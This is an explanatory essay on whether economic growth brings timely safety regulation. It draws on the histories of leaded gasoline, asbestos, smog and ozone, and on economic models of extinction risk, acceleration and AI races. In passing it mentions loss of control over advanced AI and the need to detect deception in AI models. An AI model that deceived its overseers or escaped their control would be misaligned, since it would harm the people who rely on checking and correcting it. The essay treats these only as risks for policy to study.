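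where bᵢ is person i's net benefit from the polluting activity, negative for those it hurts, and pᵢ is that person's political power.

Suppose a factory's owners gain $1 million a year by dumping waste in a river, and the people downstream lose $1.5 million. If both groups have equal power, the government stops the dumping. If the owners have twice the power, the government counts their gain as $2 million and allows the dumping. Now suppose growth doubles what the people downstream would pay for a clean river, to $3 million. If the owners still have twice the power, the government stops the dumping. But if growth has also raised the owners' power to four times that of the people downstream, their gain counts as $4 million and the dumping continues.

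To test the idea, Torras and Boyce compared countries on seven measures of air quality, river quality, and access to safe water and sanitation. They had no direct measure of power, so they used literacy, political and civil rights, and income inequality as proxies. Among countries with incomes below $5,000 per person, those with more rights did significantly better on all five measures of air and river quality. Each extra point on a 12-point scale of rights was associated with about 5 micrograms less sulfur dioxide per cubic meter of air, compared with an average of 33 across the whole sample. Higher literacy was associated with better results on four of the seven measures. Once they took these differences into account, income no longer had a significant effect on smoke or heavy particles.

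In richer countries, rights had weaker effects, and rivers in freer countries actually contained less oxygen. The results for income inequality were mixed everywhere. Torras and Boyce had only one figure for each country's rights, from 1995, while their air and river readings came from 1977 to 1991, so they couldn't test whether a country's air improved after it became freer. Some other lasting difference between countries could also explain part of the pattern. *Freedom, Growth, and the Environment* (Barrett and Graddy, 2000) also found that civil and political freedoms reduced pollution, though again only for some pollutants.

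Even where people can vote, they may get one kind of protection and not another. Michael Greenstone and Rema Hanna compared how pollution changed after each of India's environmental rules took effect with how it changed in places the rule did not yet cover. The air rules substantially improved air quality, especially one that required catalytic converters on new cars. Infant deaths fell modestly after the most successful rule, but the fall could have been due to chance. The water rules had no measurable benefit. Greenstone and Hanna cautiously concluded that Indians wanted clean air more than clean rivers, and that demand for clean air got the air rules enforced even though India's institutions were weak.

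A plausible reason for the difference is that a family with some money can boil or filter its water, or buy it in bottles, but has to breathe the same air as everyone else. Torras and Boyce made a similar point about the rich, who can satisfy their taste for a clean environment with country houses and vacations. If this explanation is right, growing wealth could weaken demand for public protection from harms such as AI-enabled fraud, provided better-off people could buy good private defenses.

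American history gives another reason to doubt that prosperity leads to regulation only by raising public demand for it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, argue that the United States turned from private lawsuits to regulation between about 1887 and 1917 because industrialization created companies rich enough to defeat the courts. These companies could hire better lawyers, influence judges or outlast injured workers. Regulators were harder to corrupt or wear down, partly because it was their job to gather evidence. In this account, growth increased the need for regulation by making the people who caused harm more powerful. Glaeser and Shleifer add that regulators can be corrupted too, and that a country with very weak rule of law may gain nothing by creating them.

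### Seventy-three years of leaded gasoline

In the early 1920s, General Motors began promoting a lead gasoline additive that stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe the warnings that followed almost at once. In 1922, a chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect on busy streets. In 1924, about a dozen workers who made the additive died, some after violent hallucinations. The next year, at a conference of scientists and manufacturers, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

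The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied only 252 people. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive.

Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who dominated that research, found lead even in workers who didn't handle the additive and in farmers from a remote Mexican village. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and, at those levels, harmless. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that the people Kehoe had used for comparison were contaminated too.

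The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to start reducing lead in gasoline in 1973. NRDC's *Global Phase-out of Lead in Gasoline Succeeds* credits NRDC's own lawsuit with forcing the agency to act. Manufacturers fought the order in court, and leaded gasoline for American cars stayed on sale until 1995. The whole process took 73 years from the first warning. Patterson published his findings 43 years after that warning, the first limits came eight years later, and the phase-out was complete 22 years after that.

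Over the first 43 years of leaded gasoline, American income per person more than doubled, and lead emissions from exhaust pipes kept growing. Richer Americans might well have paid for safer fuel if they had known they needed it. In 1925, about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used other additives, mostly alcohol, but the companies behind leaded gasoline had more to gain from lead and publicly denied that any alternative existed.

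A conflict between industries helped to end the delay. General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, sold its lead business in 1962. To meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, it planned to fit its cars with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company now needed gas stations to sell unleaded fuel. *The Market-Based Lead Phasedown* (2006) argues that tradable permits sped up the last stage of the phaseout, because refiners that cut lead early could save their unused permits for later. As leaded gasoline was phased out, the average lead level in American children's blood fell by about three quarters between 1976 and 1991.

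The history of leaded gasoline in Europe shows how much a threatened industry can slow regulation. In 1971, Britain and West Germany both decided to reduce lead on scientific advice, without much public pressure. West Germany cut the limit to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976, as planned. Britain gave itself until 1976 to reach 0.4 grams and then postponed the deadline. One likely reason is that Britain had Europe's largest lead additive factory.

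Public pressure came later in Britain and reversed government policy. In 1981, the government refused to introduce lead-free gasoline. Campaigners backed by a millionaire then publicized the scientific evidence and lobbied politicians. In April 1983, with an election approaching, an official commission recommended lead-free fuel, and the government accepted the recommendation within half an hour.

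### Copying the solution

The phase-out of leaded gasoline is also one of the best examples of countries adopting protection while still poor. Hilton and Levinson (1998), in *Factoring the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, found that lead emissions from cars rose and then fell with income. Richer people kept burning more gasoline, so the fall came from putting less lead in each gallon. Countries that began removing lead later generally finished faster, and often made one very large cut within two years. They could use fuels, engines and regulations that other countries had already tested.

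According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, when the United Nations and its partners began a campaign to eliminate it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it by 2006, at incomes far below those of the United States in 1973. National Geographic reports that the campaigners approached Rwanda, which imported all its gasoline, before Kenya, which would have had to invest in its refinery. Algeria was the last country to switch, in 2021.

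The copying was quick once it started, but many poor countries waited about 30 years after the first American limits. Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain the whole wait, because the EPA noted in a guide for other governments that many countries had already made the political decision to eliminate lead but were unsure how to do it. Even in the wealthy United States, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019) found that racing cars and aircraft still used leaded gasoline, and that it increased deaths among elderly people.

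### How long the response took

A pollution curve can turn down only after decades of avoidable harm. Levinson points out that good and bad policies can both produce an upside-down U. The dates are more informative than the curve's shape, and the table gives them for four well-known cases, with the response lag in parentheses, counted from the event in the second column.

| Harm | Warning or disaster | First major limit | Later milestone | What shortened the lag | What lengthened it |
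|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | Smog kills thousands, 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 (4 years) | Last severe smog, 1962 (10 years) | A visible disaster; cleaner fuels already on sale | Millions of household fires to replace |
| Leaded gasoline in the United States | Chemist's warning, 1922 | EPA limits, 1973 (51 years) | End of use in cars, 1995 (73 years) | Catalytic converters | Slow, invisible harm; industry control of research |
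| Asbestos in Britain | Factory inspector's report, 1898 | Dust rules for factories, 1931 (33 years) | Full ban, 1999 (101 years) | Medical studies of factory workers | Diseases that appear decades later; a cheap and useful product |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Scientific hypothesis, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13 years) | Expected recovery over Antarctica, about 2066 (92 years) | Discovery of the ozone hole; few producers; substitutes | No visible harm at first; chemicals that last for decades |

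The lags depend heavily on where the count starts. Britain passed the Clean Air Act less than four years after the great smog of December 1952, which killed about 4,000 people by the first official count. But the writer John Evelyn had complained to the king about London's coal smoke in 1661, so counting from an early warning, as the other rows do, would make the lag 295 years. The smog made a familiar harm politically urgent, but the government was still reluctant to act, and local councils needed years to set up smokeless zones and help households pay for new fireplaces.

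Asbestos killed people over decades, not in a single disaster. Britain's 1931 rules covered dust in certain asbestos factories but did little for the builders and shipyard workers who used the material. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears several decades after exposure, and about 2,500 Britons a year were still dying of it in the 2010s.

The ozone case is the most encouraging. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and not poisonous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this damage, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when spray makers had cheap alternatives. Refrigerators were harder to change, and several European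 governments resisted limits that would hurt their manufacturers.

British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits on them. It expected to sell substitutes, and common rules would stop competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole. The original treaty required only a 50 percent cut, but from 1990 governments strengthened it into a full phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

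Loss of control over advanced AI resembles ozone damage in that experts are warning about it before it has happened and only a few companies make the products involved. But people could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, whereas doing without some advanced AI systems, if that were the safest choice, would mean losing much of the benefit along with the danger. Countries and companies would probably resist much harder than they did over CFCs.

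Thirteen years could also be too long, since an economy growing by 30 percent a year would become 30 times larger in that time.

### The cases missing from the table

Four famous cases don't show how long governments usually take to regulate. The European Environment Agency, which published the history by Needleman and Gee, acknowledges that governments ignored early warnings in most of the cases in its collections. Historians have much less to write about when officials stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, so the published cases make governments look slower than they are.

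A more serious bias makes the record look too reassuring. In every case in the table, the damage was mild enough for growth and government to continue, so society could still act when it finally understood the harm. Arrow and his colleagues' objection to growing first and cleaning up later, which Stern relays, therefore applies to these histories too. They cannot show what would happen in a catastrophe that left society unable to respond.

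The margin was sometimes thin. Industry built its refrigerants around chlorine, though not to protect the ozone layer. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and in his 1995 Nobel lecture the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen said he thought that if industry had used it instead, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

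## A model in which extinction risk rises and then falls

No historical case shows how a society responds to its own extinction, so the claim that wealth would prevent it has to rest on theory. The main theory is a 2024 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. It produces an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent disaster, rises and then falls as society grows richer.

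The model's starting assumption is that every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous unless someone pays to control it. The danger eventually falls only because a planner becomes willing to pay more and more.

### What the planner chooses

Let A be the most that society could consume in a year with its current technology. A grows at a constant rate g. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of A and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = A × x. The sacrifice includes spending on things like pandemic detection and the output society loses when the planner bans a dangerous production method.

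The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. If x stays the same, a 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by α percent. If technology stays the same, cutting x by 1 percent lowers the hazard by about β percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than 1, which means that the first sacrifices buy more safety than later ones.

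They also assume that β is greater than α. Since x equals C/A, the hazard can be rewritten as

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles what society can produce. If people consume the whole gain, the hazard doubles. If they put it all into safety, the hazard halves. With β below α, the hazard would rise even if they put the whole gain into safety. The planner could then make the world safe only by shrinking consumption toward zero, which would itself amount to destroying civilization.

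The planner adds up people's utility over all future years, weighting each year by the chance that humanity survives until then and discounting later years at a rate of ρ. If ρ is 2 percent, discounting alone makes a year of life a century from now count about 14 percent as much as one today. The model therefore doesn't require the planner to have special concern for distant generations. The weighted total, V, is the value of the whole future.

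### Why safety has to wait

Letting people consume 1 percent more has a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ is the curvature of utility. It also raises the hazard by about β percent, which puts the future at greater risk. The planner gives up nothing for safety as long as the benefit is larger than the cost:

C^(1−γ) > β × δ × V.

In a poor society, the left side is large because people badly need what they consume, and the right side is small because there is little dangerous technology and the future is worth less. If γ is above 1, growth makes the left side fall and the right side rise. Once they are equal, the planner starts cutting x to keep them equal, a condition economists call the first-order condition.

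To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set g and ρ at 2 percent, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. They chose the remaining values so that a year of life is worth about four years' consumption today and the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. With these values, the left side of the condition is about 0.33 today and the right side about 0.15, so safety costs more than twice what it is worth. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety for about another 25 years. Solving their equations forward from today gives the following path.

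| Years from now | Potential consumption (today = 1) | Share people consume | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 percent | 1 | 0.11 percent |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100 percent | 1.6 | 0.18 percent |
| 75 | 4.5 | 54 percent | 2.4 | 0.14 percent |
| 125 | 12 | 29 percent | 3.5 | 0.11 percent |
| 225 | 90 | 8 percent | 7.6 | 0.07 percent |
| 325 | 665 | 2.5 percent | 17 | 0.04 percent |

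In the model, humanity's chance of surviving in the long run, counting from today, is about 65 percent. The hazard takes a century after its peak to fall back to today's level, and more than 90 percent of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. People in the last row are much richer than people today, but they forgo almost everything their technology could give them, and a real public would have to keep voting for that sacrifice.

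The 25-year wait is the least believable part of the path. Jones's model of safety spending starts from about the same risk, 1 percent over ten years, and its optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP immediately. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, too, the planner would already be making sacrifices if today's hazard were above about 0.25 percent a year. Many people who worry about AI put the danger far higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which unrestrained development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe within 18 months.

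The wait also depends on how much the first dollars spent on safety reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would lower that decade's chance of catastrophe, 1.85 percent, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate that this implies a β of about 87 or more for small sacrifices, whereas their illustration uses 2. With β at 87, the first sacrifices today would be worth about 20 times their cost.

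An appendix changes the hazard equation so that the first spending on safety is extremely effective. The planner then starts spending immediately, and spending rises smoothly while the hazard is still going up. This fits the last century better, since people have begun to spend on preventing extinction even as the danger has probably grown. The change doesn't affect how fast the hazard falls in the long run.

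### Why γ has to be above 1

Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Whether it does depends on γ.

Once the planner has started making sacrifices, the first-order condition gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V).

If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get in any one year, so V levels off. The hazard then has to fall in step with C^(1−γ). Putting the hazard equation into this condition shows that, in the long run,

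growth rate of x = −g × (α + γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

With the values above, x falls at 0.6g, so consumption grows at 0.4g. More advanced technology raises the hazard at a rate of g, while the cuts in x lower it at twice 0.6g, or 1.2g. The hazard therefore falls at 0.2g, which is 0.4 percent a year when g is 2 percent. Because it falls by a steady percentage, the hazard adds up to a finite total over time, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2.

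If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future keeps growing and the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. This is too slow for humanity to survive indefinitely. With ρ and g both at 2 percent, eventually each doubling of t halves the chance that humanity is still around.

If γ is below 1, the hazard never falls to zero. The value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consuming more, so the planner has no reason to keep making the world safer. With γ at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, after which humanity can expect to last about 200 years. If technology instead stopped advancing today and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but it would take about 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten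 civilization's life expectancy.

The hopeful result therefore depends on the value of γ, which economists dispute. Most wage studies in rich countries imply a γ below 1, if we take the standard theory literally. The value of 1.5 comes from macroeconomics, including research on saving, asset prices and how people respond to changes in pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they focus on values above 1 both to match that research and because those values produce the important results. That choice is reasonable, but it means the model isn't independent evidence that people will want enough safety.

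Even with γ at 1.5, rising wealth lowers the hazard slowly. Technology has to become 32 times as productive to halve the hazard in the long run, which takes about 175 years at 2 percent growth. Late in the process, doubling A lowers the hazard by about 13 percent, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43 percent. Persuading people to care more about the future might therefore lower the hazard more than making them richer.

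These numbers also depend on the form of the hazard equation. In another version of the model, society protects each dangerous activity with several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Each extra safeguard cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, so the planner gets more safety for the same sacrifice. With γ at 1.5, the hazard falls in the long run at half the rate of growth, which is 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent.

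### What faster growth does

Cumulative risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time society spends there, added up over all levels. Moving through the levels faster reduces the time spent at each, so a finite total gets smaller. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one may make the total finite. In this model, a permanent acceleration therefore never reduces the chance of long-run survival.

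The planner's response strengthens the effect. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have more to lose, so it is worth taking more care now. An acceleration can therefore make society safer even before incomes rise.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen if technology jumped ahead by ten years today and then grew at the usual rate. Society would skip ten years of hazard, which would raise its chance of survival slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points. This benefit depends on the jump lasting. If a boom came before risk peaked and technology then fell back to its old path, the boom would add danger while it lasted without making society safer later.

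Permanently faster growth has a much larger effect. The table shows what the same equations give for the three growth rates used earlier, starting from today's technology and with all other values unchanged.

| Growth per year | Years until the hazard peaks | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 25 | 65 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 | 92 percent |
| 30 percent | 1 | 97 percent |

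This is the strongest case for expecting an AI boom to make people safer, but it requires a very quick response. After ten years of 30 percent growth, potential consumption would be almost 14 times as large as today, and the planner would already be giving up about three quarters of it. Most of the protections in the historical record took more than ten years to go from first warning to first major limit. The table is also based on the assumption that the danger depends only on how advanced technology is, not on how fast it is changing.

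A society that stopped at today's technology would eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare it to a world sent back to 1924, which might be safer at first but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. After enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe. In their illustration, however, a society growing by 2 percent a year runs more total risk than a stagnant one for the first two and a half centuries. Growth is safer in the long run only because the stagnant society never gets any safer. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today, and only about their survival, would prefer to stop growing.

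On these numbers, pausing technology at today's level for ten years and then resuming progress would add about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The pause could easily be worth that added risk if people used the time to make AI much safer. The model doesn't include that possibility, because its only safety measure is giving up consumption.

### How the model changed

Aschenbrenner began with a more complicated model in a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. In that version, society divides its workers between making consumption goods and making safety goods, and its scientists between improving the technology for each. Producing more consumption goods raises the hazard, and producing more safety goods lowers it. Growth ultimately comes from a rising population, so speeding up growth means making the population grow faster.

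The 2024 paper dropped most of this. In its model, technology advances at a rate the planner can't change, and the planner chooses only how much consumption to give up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that numerical estimates from the older model pointed to the same conclusion about acceleration. The simpler model let them prove that conclusion and show that it holds for a much wider range of hazard equations than the one above.

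In their December 2025 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk. Much of the earlier research assumed that standing still is safe, but they object that it is also dangerous if any risky technology already exists. Below the risk-minimizing rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no tradeoff between consumption and safety.

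According to a passage from the draft quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, growth can be too fast for safety if running many dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another. Even then, the safest rate is above zero if there is any state risk, meaning danger that accrues for as long as a technology exists. Gan, who cites a January 2026 version of the draft, applies the point to AI and notes that rushing to catch up after a pause could add risk.

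That result rules out permanent stagnation as the safest path. But the general argument doesn't determine whether the safest growth rate is, say, 1 percent or 30 percent, which is what matters for AI policy.

### Does giving up consumption buy safety?

According to Harris, David Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils. Thorstad still rejects it because it ties the danger to consumption rather than technology, and an engineered virus is dangerous no matter how many cars and refrigerators people buy.

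One defense of the older model is that knowledge does no harm until somebody uses it. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, the last of three forum posts on the model by Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts, suggests that a civilization could know how to make nuclear weapons or advanced AI and still be quite safe as long as it never built them. The post calls this a speculative judgment. This defense is not very reassuring about AI, since companies have strong reasons to build whatever they know how to build.

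Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to the criticism. In the 2024 equation, the hazard rises with the level of technology even if the planner holds x fixed. Giving up consumption can also mean banning a dangerous technology, which would deal with the virus better than buying fewer cars.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a version of it remains. The planner can still lower the hazard as far as necessary by giving up output, because the equation makes the hazard zero when x is zero. For AI, that requires society to know which systems to ban or which research to fund, and to be able to enforce its choices. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, or a rival country won't stop building one, a greater willingness to pay may do little to reduce the hazard. In that case, β would be small, and the condition that β exceeds α might not hold.

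Snodin and Holness-Tofts raise the broader problem that the numbers in the hazard equation may not stay fixed. Their examples concern the 2020 model but apply equally to α and β. Safety technology might be weak now and become powerful later, perhaps because mature AI helps to prevent disasters. Someone who measured its power today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. Society might also move toward safer products, so that each further increase in consumption added less danger. The numbers could also change for the worse if a new kind of AI made existing safeguards useless.

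Nobody has measured either number over time, and the history of pollution suggests they would be hard to estimate even for harms we can observe. Snodin and Holness-Tofts, who wrote their review with input from Trammell, concluded that the 2020 model should change people's views on its main conclusions only a little. One of the few conclusions they considered robust was the more modest one that as people get better off, they care more about preserving their future relative to consuming more now, so the best amount to spend on preventing extinction goes up.

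### Optimal policy and partial acceleration

Popular accounts have drawn stronger conclusions than the model supports. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all, and 2PM tells executives that risk "is outrun" rather than removed by waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. One of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner, so keeping rules permanently light would remove a main reason that faster growth is safer.

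The result also applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. The paper gives the example of biotechnology, where encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. It adds that developing risky technologies sooner, without the ones that reduce danger, does not necessarily lower cumulative risk. An AI boom could meet this condition if AI improved safety research and government as quickly as it improved AI. If the boom mainly made AI systems more capable, the theorem about faster growth would not cover it.

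The assumption that matters most in practice is that policy is optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, for instance if safety measures follow a fixed timetable while technology speeds up. They think policy failures would make slower growth safer only if they were severe and lasting, but they also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments' response to existential risk is already far from optimal. If governments never responded, x would stay at 1 and the hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration would double every 35 years at 2 percent growth, or every two and a half years at 30 percent.

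## When danger grows faster than the response

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner updates safety policy as soon as technology changes, and each sacrifice for safety immediately reduces the danger. In practice, protection has often arrived decades late, and no amount of money can buy some protections until researchers have worked out what to build. These delays matter more when technology advances faster.

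### Protection on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain. The hazard rate is

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2),

where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. Here x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer on their own timetable, however fast technology advances.

Suppose technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the hazard falls in proportion to (1 + t)^(−1.5). Its sum over all future years is finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If k is 1.5, the hazard falls only in proportion to (1 + t)^(−0.5). Its sum then grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, even though each year is safer than the one before.

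Technology that grows by a steady percentage, even 2 percent a year, eventually outruns this schedule. Suppose instead that protection also improves by a steady percentage. The hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, technology raises it at the rate of growth, and new safeguards lower it by 4 percent a year. With growth of 2 percent, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 5 percent. At 10 percent, it is certain to happen eventually, with an even chance that it happens within about 63 years. At 30 percent, there is an even chance that it happens within only 20 years. The Green Solow model has the same condition for pollution, which falls in the long run only if abatement technology improves faster than output grows.

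Biotechnology may be a real case in which defenses develop on a separate schedule from the danger. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more productive. People become healthier and richer, but terrorists also learn to engineer deadly viruses sooner. The best defense might come from AI companies, which work largely outside those institutions, so the grants don't speed it up. If the weapons would have arrived five years before the defense, and the grants bring the weapons forward by another five, the dangerous period doubles to ten years.

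How much this matters depends on whose forecasts one believes. Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament whose participants debated long-run risks. The median subject expert gave an 8 percent chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity over a five-year period. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 1.5 percent. Clancy puts the experts' forecasts of the yearly risk of extinction at 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' numbers, faster science can do more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about a century of present welfare. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' numbers, with which faster science does more good than harm unless one values the distant future extremely highly.

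### Danger that comes from each advance

In these examples, danger depends on how advanced technology is, but it could also come from the act of advancing. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An asteroid strike is a state risk, because the chance of one grows with every year that humanity cannot deflect asteroids. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from each move to a new level of technology, such as training a stronger AI model whose behavior nobody yet knows.

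In Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each technological advance carries some chance of killing everyone, however quickly the next one follows. Pulling the trigger ten times in an hour is no more dangerous than pulling it ten times in a year. Speed therefore doesn't change the chance of eventual catastrophe if the same advances are still made, but stopping early lowers it by avoiding the later ones.

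Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize the idea by letting the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). In Jones's case, ζ = 1. If ζ is greater than 1, running two experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous per year as running one. The table shows ten experiments, each with a 1 percent hazard if run alone over a year.

| ζ | Chance of catastrophe, one experiment a year for ten years | Chance of catastrophe, all ten in one year |
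|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 27 percent |

One plausible reason to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI is that a company that trains its models one after another can use what it learns from the first to make the second safer, which it can't do if it trains them all at once. But nobody has measured ζ, and Gan, whose paper models the AI case directly, assumes it is 1.

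Faster progress does less harm when a planner responds to the danger. As progress speeds up, the danger per year rises, so the planner gives up more consumption, and each year of sacrifice applies to more experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner has started making sacrifices, a brief acceleration adds to cumulative risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1). This threshold is 5 with the values in their illustration, but it is still 1 before the sacrifices begin.

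They warn that the model exaggerates this advantage because it assumes one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses works like that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A reliable way to detect deception would help with every model, but people still have to test each model.

Faster growth can reduce total state risk while increasing total transition risk. If ζ is 2 and nobody adjusts safety policy, total state risk is proportional to 1/g, where g is the growth rate, and total transition risk is proportional to g. If state risk is 25 times as large as transition risk at 2 percent growth, the safest growth rate is 10 percent, and even 30 percent is safer than 2 percent. If state risk is only four times as large, the safest rate is 4 percent, and 30 percent growth carries three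 times as much total risk as 2 percent growth.

### What a ten-year lag does

Most governments respond to danger late, rather than at once or on a fixed timetable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper does not include a response lag, but adding one of L years to its illustration shows how much harm the delay does at different growth rates.

On the falling part of their curve, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy, x, shrinks at a rate of 0.6g. If policy is right for the technology of L years ago, x is too high by a factor of e^(0.6gL). The hazard is proportional to x², so it is too high by a factor of e^(1.2gL). Faster growth also shortens the time spent at each level of technology, in proportion to 1/g. Cumulative risk is therefore proportional to

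e^(1.2gL) / g.

Cumulative risk is lowest when the annual growth rate g equals 1/(1.2L), where L is the lag in years. With a ten-year lag, the safest growth rate is about 8 percent. The table shows cumulative risk relative to that of a society that grows by 2 percent a year and responds immediately.

| Response lag | 2 percent growth | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Safest growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
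| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | The faster the better |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 17 percent |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8 percent |
| 20 years | 1.6 | 2.2 | 89 | 4 percent |

With a ten-year lag, growth of 30 percent carries about 1.9 times as much risk as growth of 2 percent. But growth of 10 percent is still much safer than growth of 2 percent, so a lag this long undermines the case for explosive growth but not for a boom.

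The calculation assumes that growth compounds continuously, that the lag is equally long at every growth rate, and that policy is ideal apart from being late. The table also includes risk only from a point well after people have begun to make sacrifices. If it started from the peak of the hazard instead, the ratio of 1.9 would drop to about 1.3 and the safest rate would be about 9 percent. The calculation also sets γ at 1.5, which is higher than most wage studies suggest.

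The result also depends on how long the lag is. If both societies respond with the same delay, 30 percent growth is safer than 2 percent growth as long as the delay is under about eight years, because the faster-growing society passes through each dangerous level 15 times as quickly. Britain passed the Clean Air Act four years after the great smog, which would be fast enough. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, which would be too slow, and American limits on leaded gasoline came 51 years after the first warning, which would be far too slow.

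### Safety that takes time as well as money

A government that acts late can still catch up if it knows what to do. With AI safety it may not know, because researchers still have to discover much of the protection. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among paying customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. In this setup, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

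The scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The company usually uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. Each month of research at that level cuts all later hazards by 8.3 percent, so halving them takes about eight months.

Putting all the computing power into safety gives safety 20 times as much as usual, but learning speeds up only 2.7-fold. Half of the usual learning doesn't speed up because it needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the company learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Even then, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

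Now suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this ceiling, so the company must halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company did nothing but safety research. The regulator also faces a deadline, because a rival would catch up if the company fell more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, finds that a team with a large enough lead can sometimes take as much care as society would want and still win.

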